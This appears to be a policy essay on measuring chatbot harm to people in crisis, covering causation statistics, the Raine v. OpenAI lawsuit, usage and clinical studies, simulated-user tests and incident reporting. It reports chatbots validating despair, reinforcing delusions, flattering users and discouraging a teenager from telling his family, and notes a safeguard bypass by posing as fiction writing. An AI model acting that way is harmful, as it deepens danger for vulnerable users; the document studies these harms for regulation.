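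In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues calculate different figures for the same two treatments, finding that Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. They count all 20 people whom Treatment 2 kills, including the 10 whom the disease would have killed, because the treatment killed them first. They also count 16 of the 20 patients who die after Treatment 1, because those 16 would have survived with Treatment 2. They object to using no treatment as the default, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. A chatbot company could exploit that default by having its chatbot end every conversation with a person in crisis.

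Richens and colleagues allow other defaults, such as standard clinical practice. But if the default is a standard crisis protocol, a company that follows it harms nobody by definition, even if its replies drive some users to despair. Beckers and colleagues avoid this problem by using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Richens and colleagues object that this definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for complex models.

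Both definitions are of little use without evidence about individuals, which a trial can only partly supply. A trial of Treatment 2 would show that 50 per cent of patients die without it and 20 per cent die with it. Those figures fit a treatment that kills no one who would have lived without it, but they also fit one that kills 20 of every 100 patients treated. Even a perfect trial of a chatbot would have this limit, because no one can be observed both using it and not using it.

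### Whether to count the net or the gross

Suppose a million people in crisis use a chatbot for a year. Without it, 1,000 of them would have died by suicide. The chatbot prevents 300 of those deaths and contributes to 100 others, so 800 people die. A rival chatbot prevents 200 deaths and contributes to none, so 800 people die with it too. A regulator who looked only at the net figure of 200 lives saved would rate the two as equal, even though the first chatbot contributed to 100 deaths. If its maker could prevent those deaths without losing any of the 300 rescues, the total would fall to 700.

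The best argument for judging a chatbot by its net effect is that doing so gives everyone the lowest chance of dying. Before anybody knows who will be helped or harmed, the chatbot lowers each user's risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,250. If a regulator withdrew it because of the 100, another 300 people would die. Their families would grieve as much, though they would never know that a chatbot could have helped. Another argument is that trials measure net effects. Beckers and colleagues report that the statisticians Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule in medicine, which is to treat a patient whenever the average effect is positive.

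The best argument for counting gross rather than net deaths is that the 100 people who died got nothing in exchange for their lives. A surgeon who has saved 300 patients must still answer for operating on one while drunk. On a purely net count, a chatbot that prevented 300 deaths could contribute to 299 others and still count as an improvement. Beckers and colleagues make a similar point with a hospital that kills a healthy passer-by for his organs and saves five patients. Hardly anyone would allow this, even though it saves four lives on balance.

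A compromise is to count both but give harm more weight. Mueller and Pearl, who disagree with Dawid and Senn, appear to favour treating only if:

benefit > (1 + λ) × harm

With 300 deaths prevented and 100 caused, the chatbot passes as long as λ is below 2. Only a regulator who considered causing a death more than three times as bad as failing to prevent one would withdraw it. Beckers and colleagues would also add a penalty if the harm fell disproportionately on one group. If most of the people saved were adults and most of those who died were teenagers, even a regulator who usually counted only net lives saved might hesitate to allow the chatbot.

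Regulators should probably use a chatbot's net effect to decide whether it may stay on the market, and its gross harm to decide what its maker must fix and whom the maker must compensate. They would still need to check how each fix changes the net effect, since a fix may create new risks.

### More likely than not

In a civil lawsuit, the family usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the death. Courts sometimes infer this from statistics about a group. The *relative risk*, or RR, is the rate of a harm among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. If users in crisis die at a rate of 30 per 100,000 a year and similar non-users at 20, RR is 1.5. Of every 30 deaths among users, 20 would have happened anyway and 10 are excess, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular one is a third. In general:

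probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

This exceeds one half only when RR is above 2, so some American courts have looked for a doubled risk. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a federal appeals court held in 1995 that families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects needed evidence that it had more than doubled the risk.

The threshold produces odd results for values of RR just below and above it. Suppose 100 deaths would have happened anyway. If RR is 1.9, there are 190 deaths, of which the chatbot caused 90, and no family can win on the statistics. If RR is 2.1, there are 210 deaths, of which it caused 110, and all 210 families can win.

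RR is also an average, and the average may not fit the person who died. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on nine users in ten but triples the risk for the tenth, because it starts agreeing with that user's hopeless remarks. The overall RR is 1.2, which gives a probability of causation of 17 per cent. For the users it agreed with, RR is 3 and the probability is 67 per cent. A family with the chat history can show which group their relative was in, if researchers have measured the groups separately.

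The formula fails more badly for a product that also saves lives. In the example with 800 deaths instead of 1,000, RR is 0.8 and the formula gives minus 25 per cent, which is impossible. The true figure is 100 out of 800, or 12.5 per cent. Richens and colleagues give the quantity a court wants, the *probability of necessity*, which is the chance that someone who used the chatbot and died would have lived without it. The simple formula equals this probability only if the chatbot never prevents a death, and otherwise gives a minimum.

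It can also miss deaths that a product brings forward. If a user who would have died in November dies in June because of a chatbot, the user loses five months of life, but the number of deaths that year is the same. In 1999, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland criticised courts and expert witnesses for this mistake. Self-selection can also distort RR, as it does comparisons with the background rate.

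### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, after whom California named SB 1119, was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. According to their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They allege that it validated his despair, gave him harmful information, and discouraged him from showing his family how he felt.

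The Raines base their case on several things they say OpenAI could have done differently. They argue that ChatGPT could have ended the conversation automatically. They say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm but never intervened, although ChatGPT already cut off requests for copyrighted material. They also argue that if OpenAI had warned parents about the risks, they would have monitored or stopped his use. They allege that the design and the lack of warnings were each a "substantial factor" in his death.

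Miers and Yeh's warning about chatbots that end conversations applies to the first alternative. But the family needs to show only that ending the conversation would have helped Adam, who by their account had a family he loved and relied on. However, a jury applying the risk-utility test would also have to consider whether ending the conversation would be a good rule for every user.

OpenAI responded in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its filing, which calls the death a tragedy that "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company says that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also says that he looked for information elsewhere, including on another AI platform, and that he reached out to people he trusted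 and felt ignored. It says he got around the safeguards by pretending to be writing about a character, and broke the terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm.

Most of these points are about what would have happened without ChatGPT. The years of suicidal thoughts suggest that he was in danger anyway, but how much this weakens the family's case depends on how a chatbot adds to risk. If a chatbot adds one percentage point to anyone's risk of death, the probability of causation is 50 per cent for someone whose risk was 1 per cent (an RR of 2), but only 20 per cent for someone whose risk was already 4 per cent. If it instead doubles everyone's risk, the probability is 50 per cent for both. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth, though a hopeless reply could plausibly do more damage to someone already close to despair.

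The argument about other sources is a claim of pre-emption, and it could matter a great deal in California. The state's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that is more than remote or trivial, and normally adds that conduct doesn't qualify if the same harm would have occurred without it. That sentence would favor OpenAI if the company could show that another source would have had the same effect. However, the family's complaint is about much more than information that a website might have supplied. It also concerns the chatbot's role as his confidant for months, which a website would not have filled.

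The 100 referrals are evidence that ChatGPT did some of what it should have done, but they don't cancel out whatever it wrote between them. The misuse argument differs from the others because it concerns who is responsible for the death, and it would apply even if the teenager would have lived without ChatGPT. It seems weak, since a company can easily foresee that a teenager in crisis will break its terms of use. OpenAI may have more success arguing that the suicide was an independent act that broke the chain of causation. American courts have traditionally treated suicide this way, with exceptions such as cases where the defendant had a duty to prevent it.

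MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate the Raines' suit with 11 other wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. By late July there were about two dozen suits. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, filed three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

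No court appears to have ruled, after hearing evidence, on whether a chatbot caused a death. Garcia's case against Character Technologies settled before trial. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but the ruling was about overlap with the state cases, not causation, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that causation will decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims and will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

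Juries in these cases will have unusually detailed evidence. A chatbot's user may leave thousands of dated messages, whereas a patient who takes a harmful drug leaves no hour-by-hour record of its effects. The messages show what the user was thinking before and after each reply, and sometimes that he was planning to tell somebody, but they can't show whether he would have done so.

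## What the data on chatbot harm show

Regulators need to know how often chatbots harm people, but nobody has measured that directly. Companies and researchers have counted other things, such as signs of distress in conversations, mentions of chatbots in medical notes, and bad replies to simulated users. Readers can easily misread these figures if they overlook what was counted or the total it was counted from.

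### Signs of distress in conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and confidence), and 0.15 per cent may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. With 1.2 billion users, 0.07 per cent is 840,000 people a week. Some users belong to more than one group, so adding the figures would count them more than once.

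The numerator includes everyone who shows signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. It includes both a woman whom ChatGPT persuades to call a crisis line and one whom it drives further into despair.

The software that looks for these signs also makes mistakes. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. When a condition is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can account for many of the users flagged. Suppose that 0.10 per cent of users are planning suicide. If the software catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.06 per cent of everyone else, it flags 0.15 per cent of users, and two in five of those are false alarms. But the software must also miss some people who hide their intentions, so the true share could be higher than 0.15 per cent.

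The definition of a mental health conversation can affect the measured share even more than the software does. The medical reference service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The share concerning mental health was 0.21 per cent when the definition required a real person to be seeking help for a psychological problem. It was 4.90 per cent, 23 times as high, when the subject merely had to come up.

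OpenAI does not appear to have updated its three estimates since October 2025, although its reported number of users has risen from more than 900 million in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) to more than a billion in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Anyone who multiplies the 2025 share by the current number of users assumes that new users are in crisis as often as the old ones. OpenAI's newer figures mostly describe ChatGPT's replies. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 per cent. It does not give the starting point, so the share of safe responses might have risen from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90.

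OpenAI published its first report on teenagers in October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch. The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but regulators should worry about the heaviest users, who could number up to 200,000 in every ten million. OpenAI also said that when ChatGPT reminded teenagers to take a break, nearly half paused or stopped within five minutes. Some of them would have stopped anyway, so the reminder's effect can't be measured without a baseline.

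Anthropic's published figures for Claude are per conversation, not per user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to false beliefs, to moral judgements that were not the user's own, or to actions that conflicted with the user's values. They rated about 1 in 1,300 conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300.

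These are potential harms, since the software analyzed single conversations, which rarely showed what a user went on to believe or do. Sharma and colleagues did find some users who acted on conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with more potential for harm got more approval than average. Approval is therefore a poor measure of safety, which is a problem for companies that train chatbots on user ratings.

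Google appears to have published no comparable estimate for Gemini.

### Cases in medical records

Doctors' notes are more direct evidence of actual harm. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 in the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read those patients' notes.

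The researchers ended up with 73 patients. Chatbot use seemed to have made psychosis worse in 28 of them. Another 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for instance to find recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. In the first group, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and set off new ones in 3. The AI had become the subject of the delusion in 6 others, and 1 fitted no category.

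Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, though chatbots did not necessarily cause their illnesses. An episode counted as the first if the patient was seeking psychiatric care for psychotic symptoms for the first time when clinicians noted the chatbot use. Symptoms can begin long before a patient seeks care, and 25 of the 28 had already taken psychiatric medication. Among the 17 patients whose chatbot use was harmless, only 3 were in a first episode. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. That is plausible, but clinicians may also ask more about recent habits when they first meet a patient.

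The paper describes its denominator in two ways. In the results, the 28 cases are 0.013 per cent of everyone receiving mental health care, which fits the arithmetic. In the discussion, that percentage is "conditional on a patient receiving a psychosis diagnosis", which would mean dividing by only the patients with psychosis. If 1 patient in 20 had such a diagnosis, the same 28 cases would be 0.26 per cent of them, 20 times the published figure.

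*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2025) reports a search of psychiatric notes from one Danish region for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The search found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. Aarhus University's *New research* puts the number of patients screened at nearly 54,000, which gives a rate of 0.07 per cent, about five times Vanderbilt's.

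The Danish and Vanderbilt studies differ in too many ways for the fivefold gap between their results to show that chatbots are more dangerous in Denmark. The Danish study counted worsened mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as well as delusions, while the Vanderbilt study counted only psychosis. The Danish patients came from a regional psychiatric service and may have been more severely ill than the Vanderbilt patients, who included everyone who received any mental health care at the medical centre. The studies also searched for different words, in different languages and over different periods, and Danish clinicians may be more likely to record that a patient uses ChatGPT.

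Both teams probably missed many cases, because a clinician had to learn about the chatbot, think it worth mentioning and use a word the researchers had searched for. Østergaard, who leads the Danish group, calls the 38 the tip of the iceberg. The notes could also overstate the harm, since a clinician who sees a patient with delusions talking to ChatGPT may blame it for a deterioration that would have happened anyway. The Danish researchers say they have not shown a causal link. They also found patients who used chatbots in ways that might help, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

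Neither study can show whether the problem is growing. Danish clinicians recorded harmful chatbot use more often over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to their greater awareness of it. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but that stretch made up more than half of the study period, and far more people were using chatbots by then.

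Three of the figures above are close to 0.07 per cent: 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations (0.077 per cent) might severely distort someone's view of reality, and 0.07 per cent of the Danish patients seemed to have come to harm. The similarity is a coincidence. The figures are shares of different things (users in a week, conversations, and psychiatric patients over several years), so they do not support one another. Bergson and colleagues make this mistake when they write that their 0.013 per cent, a share of patients, "converges" with OpenAI's figures, which include an estimate that 0.01 per cent of messages show signs of psychosis or mania.

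### Accounts from people who say they were harmed

The Human Line Project, a support group, collects accounts from people who believe a chatbot damaged their own or someone else's mental health. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, received between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians judged that 102 (55 per cent) described delusions, and in about half of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. More than half of the 185 accounts mentioned social isolation, and 17 per cent mentioned a lost job. Four accounts, all written by someone other than the person who died, described a suicide.

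The 55 per cent is a share of people who came forward to report harm, so it does not measure a user's risk. A group that asked for stories of chatbots saving lives could also collect 185 of them. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as an early warning, not an estimate of how common the harm is.

The accounts may understate how many of the people harmed had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, so they don't show that chatbots mostly harm people who were well. Only a third mention a diagnosis, but the share is 55 per cent among people writing about themselves and 9 per cent among those writing about somebody else, who may not have known about one or thought to mention it. Most of the dated harms began in the middle of 2025, soon after OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. That was also around when the group started collecting accounts, and people tend to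 report recent events.

The accounts are most useful for deciding what to look for. The most common theme among the delusions was that the AI was conscious, and companies can test whether their chatbots encourage that belief.

News reports have the same weakness to a greater degree, because journalists choose the most striking cases. The New York Times documented more than 50 mental health crises, with nine hospital admissions and three deaths, according to Public Health Post's *AI-Generated Depression*. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* describes a review of 36 cases from the media in which adolescents disproportionately had the worst outcomes. This may mean that adolescents are at greater risk, or that newspapers are more likely to report a 15-year-old's death than a 50-year-old's.

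### Surveys of users

Surveys include people who have come to no harm, so they provide a proper denominator for calculating rates. In a survey described by Public Health Post, Perlis and colleagues questioned 20,847 American adults. About 10 per cent used generative AI every day, and they reported more symptoms of depression than people who used it less. The link was stronger for personal use than for school or work. Daily users aged 45 to 64 were 50 per cent more likely to have symptoms than less frequent users of the same age.

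A survey taken at one moment can't show whether depression or AI use came first. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone's mood, but depressed people turn to it more often. Of 20,000 adults, 4,000 are depressed. If 14 per cent of the depressed adults and 9 per cent of the others use AI daily, there are 2,000 daily users, of whom 28 per cent are depressed, compared with 19 per cent of everyone else. Daily users would be almost 50 per cent more likely to be depressed even though AI had harmed nobody.

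In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through a paid-survey website. Of the 952 respondents they analysed, 28 per cent scored high on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk. A high score is not a diagnosis, and most people who have one are not psychotic. The high scorers were no more likely than the others to have tried generative AI, but among those who had, 22 per cent used it several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of the low scorers. They were also more likely to treat a chatbot as a friend or therapist. Between 13 and 31 per cent of them, depending on the question, reported experiences with AI that resembled delusions.

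Buck and Maheux express the difference in heavy use as an odds ratio of 2.56. The *odds* of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. An odds ratio is the same in both directions, so it would be 2.56 whether heavy use brought on the symptoms or the symptoms brought on heavy use. The figure therefore doesn't by itself show that heavy use doubled the risk of symptoms, which is the kind of evidence some American courts look for.

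Following people over time helps show whether chatbots cause harm, but it isn't always enough. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers had assigned people to different kinds of conversation but not to different amounts of use, and everyone used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't establish that using it more, or using it at all, made people lonelier or more dependent.

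### Tests with simulated users

Tests with simulated users, such as VERA-MH, show how a chatbot behaves without putting anyone at risk. The evidence that VERA-MH's grading software agrees with clinicians comes from *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians rated 90 conversations from an early version of VERA-MH. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the software's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

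However, the clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, and they worked for Spring Health, which developed the test. Bentley and colleagues warn against treating the test as a comprehensive certification.

It is easy to mistake a test score for a harm rate. In October 2025, OpenAI's new model gave a fully compliant reply in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide in the company's own test. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it said the error rates did not represent normal use. A reply could also fail for reasons other than a missing referral. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nevertheless reported the result as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 per cent of the time.

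A chatbot's measured failure rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer simulated conversations, the figure was 86 per cent. When the model had to take over real conversations, some of which older models had handled badly, it was 91 per cent. The failure rate therefore ranged from 1.4 to 14 per cent. A regulator who allowed at most 5 per cent would have to specify the test, because the model would pass the first and fail the other two.

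Tests are much better at comparing one model with another. Transluce, a non-profit research group, ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models from eight developers and published the results in August 2026. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed suicide, but they would still help with a story that might really be about the user's own death. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations, which made the simulated ones more realistic, but many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases.

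Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with 810 conversations and nine chatbots in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Newer models generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Replies became more worrying as conversations went on, especially with simulated users who had psychosis or mania.

Their method could exaggerate the danger because the simulated users were trying to make the chatbot fail, which few real users do. It could also understate the danger because each conversation lasted at most ten exchanges, whereas *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety testing, describes people who drift into delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only moderately (a correlation of 0.41). It seems easier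 to agree on whether a chatbot asked about suicide than on whether its reply was concerning.

If the newer models are this much safer, the medical records are about products that most people no longer use. Data on actual harm only become available years later, and current models have been evaluated with simulated users.

### From a bad reply to a death

To get from a test score to a number of deaths, a regulator would need several other figures:

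deaths caused a year = weeks in crisis × share of those weeks with a dangerous reply × chance that such a reply causes a death

OpenAI's estimate implies about 93.6 million user-weeks in crisis a year. If 1 per cent of those weeks include a dangerous reply, and 1 in 1,000 such replies causes a death that would not otherwise have happened, ChatGPT would cause 936 deaths a year. At 1 death per 100,000 dangerous replies, it would cause about 9. If 9 per cent of the weeks include a dangerous reply, as a careless reading of OpenAI's test might suggest, the two totals rise to about 8,400 and 84.

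| Share of weeks with a dangerous reply | 1 death per 1,000 dangerous replies | 1 death per 100,000 dangerous replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 936 | 9 |
| 9 per cent | 8,424 | 84 |

No published data rule out any of these four numbers. A test can help estimate the share of dangerous replies if the simulated users resemble real ones, but it can't measure the chance that a reply kills someone, which accounts for most of the uncertainty.

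### Comparisons with other risks

Harm figures for a chatbot can be fairly compared with those for an antidepressant or a boiler only if both cover the same kind of event over a similar period. Both must also include either all such events or only those the product caused.

Studies of psychotherapy and social media provide figures on possible harm that mostly don't exist for chatbots. In 2016 Crawford and colleagues reported a survey of more than 14,000 people in England and Wales who had received psychological treatment. About 5 per cent said it had caused lasting bad effects. In 2021 Perlis and colleagues reported on 5,395 American adults who were not depressed at the start of their study. Facebook users had about 40 per cent higher odds than non-users of later reporting worse symptoms of depression. The table compares these figures with those for gas, electricity and antidepressants, and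 gives the matching chatbot figure where one exists.

| Measure | Chatbots | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths caused, per person per year | Unknown | Gas in Britain, late 1990s: 1 in 1.5 million. Electricity in British homes, 1980s: about 1 in 1.4 million |
| Suicidal thoughts or behaviour during a short trial | ChatGPT: no safety incidents among 60 users, so up to 5 per cent is possible | Antidepressants in under-18s: 4 per cent, compared with 2 per cent on placebo |
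| Share of users who report lasting bad effects | Unknown | Psychological treatment: about 5 per cent |
| Odds of worse depressive symptoms later | Unknown | Facebook: about 40 per cent higher for users |

Only the trials allow a comparison, and it is inconclusive. The ChatGPT trial was too small to rule out a rate as high as the one for antidepressants. It also excluded people in psychiatric treatment, whereas the young people in the antidepressant trials were patients.

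Comparing rates that cover different harms, populations or periods can make chatbots look misleadingly safe or dangerous. OpenAI's 0.15 per cent is a share of all users in one week, most of them well, whereas the 4 per cent for antidepressants is a share of young patients over a whole trial, so the two figures do not show that ChatGPT is almost 27 times safer. The 28 cases among Vanderbilt's patients, or 1 in 7,700, are of worsened psychosis among psychiatric patients over 40 months. That rate is almost 200 times the risk from gas, but the gas figure counts deaths in the whole population in one year, so the ratio does not show how much more dangerous chatbots are.

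The survey of daily AI users by Perlis and colleagues shouldn't be compared with the Facebook figure either, although both are about depression. The Facebook study followed people who were not depressed at first, so unlike the survey, it could show whether Facebook use or depression came first.

### What is missing

The medical studies don't include a count of patients who used chatbots. Vanderbilt's 215,712 patients include many who never did. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, estimates of the share of people who use chatbots for their mental health range from about 25 to 50 per cent, but hardly any of these estimates are for patients. If a quarter of Vanderbilt's patients used chatbots, the rate of recorded harm among users would be 1 in 1,900, and if half did, it would be 1 in 3,900.

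The data also lack a comparison group of equally ill patients who did not use chatbots. The 17 users at Vanderbilt who were not harmed can't serve as one. Taken literally, the Vanderbilt figures would imply that chatbots harm 28 in every 45 patients with psychosis who use them (62 per cent), but clinicians have little reason to record harmless uses, such as asking ChatGPT for a recipe.

Tech Policy Press partly blames the companies' intentional secrecy for the lack of knowledge. The dispute about ChatGPT's alerts to parents is an example. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents, and no alerts arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that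 most of the tests had probably ended by then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough. Alerts did reach parents of accounts with several weeks of such conversations.

A dozen accounts can reveal a fault but not how common it is. OpenAI could show how common it is by publishing how many alerts it should have sent and how many it sent. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, OpenAI has not disclosed the rate of missed alerts, the number of linked accounts, or how long alerts take to arrive. OpenAI may not know everything that happens on ChatGPT. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

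### Incident reports

In the United States, makers of drugs and consumer goods must report such information to regulators. A drug manufacturer generally has 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious side effect that isn't on the label. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that its consumer product may have a defect that could seriously injure people. Both must report even without proof that the product caused an injury.

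Incident reports don't show how often harm occurs, because many people never report it and publicity prompts others to do so. Drug regulators partly solve this problem by comparing the mix of reports about one drug with the mix about others. Suppose a regulator receives 200 reports about one chatbot, of which 40 concern delusions, and 1,000 reports about its competitors, of which 50 concern delusions. Delusions make up 20 per cent of the first chatbot's reports and 5 per cent of the others', a ratio of 4. The regulator should investigate the first chatbot, even if it doesn't know how many people use each one. The comparison can mislead if a newspaper has just linked that chatbot to delusions, but an investigation would probably reveal this.

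No equivalent system covers chatbots as a whole, though several laws come close:

- The annual reports under California's SB 243 will cover referrals and protocols, not deaths or injuries.
- California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Its definition is about catastrophes and loss of control, so a single suicide would not normally qualify.
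- The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires companies to report accidents, if the European Commission is right that it covers chatbots.
- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to the European Commission's AI Office.

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is the most promising, because it can apply to the models behind popular chatbots even though ordinary conversation is not a high-risk use. But an incident counts only if an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to the harm, so a company that denies causing a suicide, as OpenAI does in the Raines' case, may decide that it has nothing to report. The Act also doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives.

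A better rule would require a report whenever a company learns of a death or hospital admission soon after a user discussed suicide or delusional beliefs with its chatbot, whatever the company thinks was the cause. The report should name the model version and state whether the company's software had flagged the user. As with reports about drugs, most would involve people whom the product didn't harm, and the regulator would be responsible for identifying the cases where it did.

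### Which inputs are known

A regulator deciding today whether a chatbot's risk is tolerable would have little reliable data beyond the number of users.

| Input | Present state | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Known from the companies, though not by age and country | Disclosure |
| Share in crisis each week | One estimate by OpenAI, from 2025 | Clinicians' review of a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations |
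| Number of different people in crisis each year | Guess, between 1.8 million and 93.6 million for ChatGPT | Following accounts anonymously for a year |
| Share of people in crisis who get a dangerous reply | Guess, though tests can rank models | The same clinicians' review |
| Chance that a dangerous reply causes a death or a delusion | Guess | Comparing chats just before a crisis with earlier ones |
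| Deaths expected without the chatbot | Guess | Following similar people who do and don't use one |
| Deaths prevented by a precaution | Guess | Introducing it for randomly chosen users first |

A company could fill in the first four rows from data it already has. The clinicians would need to read some conversations that the software did not flag, because the flagged ones would show them its false alarms but not the cases it missed.

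To study how likely a dangerous reply is to cause harm, researchers could use a *case-crossover* study, in which each person serves as their own comparison. They would recruit people who had survived a suicide attempt or recovered from psychosis and who agreed to share their chat histories. For each person, they would compare the chatbot's replies in the week before the crisis with those from an ordinary week a few months earlier. If dangerous replies were much more common in the week before the crisis, they might have contributed to it. This method controls for lasting differences between people, such as age or a long history of depression. However, a person already sinking into despair may have written darker messages and received worse replies as a result. The study would also leave out everyone who died, unless their families shared the messages.

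Random assignment would address the problem that users may have been in despair before they turned to a chatbot. Suppose OpenAI gave a new crisis response to a random half of the 1.8 million users in crisis in a given week, and 1 in 1,000 of the other half, or 900 people, attempted suicide within a month. If 750 of the users given the new response attempted suicide, the difference would be far larger than chance would normally produce.

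OpenAI can easily assign users to groups at random, but it can't see who attempts suicide afterwards. If 2 per cent of users agreed to share their medical records, researchers would expect 18 attempts in one group and 15 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They could get enough data by matching accounts to hospital records without asking each user, much as Danish researchers link national health registers. But, like human review, this could stop some people from confiding in the chatbot.

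## Why the public tolerates some risks and not others

Gas was already a broadly acceptable risk in late-1990s Britain, killing about 1 in 1,510,000 people a year, but HSE still enforced the rules firmly because the public was concerned about landlords who skipped safety checks. Their tenants ran a higher risk than most people, but that doesn't fully explain the concern. Suppose that half of the deaths, about 19 a year, happened among 500,000 of these tenants. Each tenant's annual risk would be about 1 in 26,000, still well within HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. People probably objected to the landlords' conduct as well as to the size of the risk, because the landlords saved the price of a check while tenants who knew nothing about the danger might die.

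HSE calls such objections societal concern. Its definition gives particular weight to threats that could damage the institutions responsible for protecting people, such as Parliament or the government, because the public may stop trusting a regulator after a disaster even if the precautions were good.

According to HSE, hazards tend to cause public concern when they could kill many people at once, are hard to judge intuitively, threaten vulnerable groups such as children, or expose some people to the risk while others get the benefits. Familiar hazards that people choose for a benefit, and that harm one person at a time, usually cause little concern. Chatbots fit parts of both descriptions. Hundreds of millions of people choose to use them and any deaths happen one at a time, but some users are children and nobody can easily judge the danger.

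### Voluntary and imposed risks

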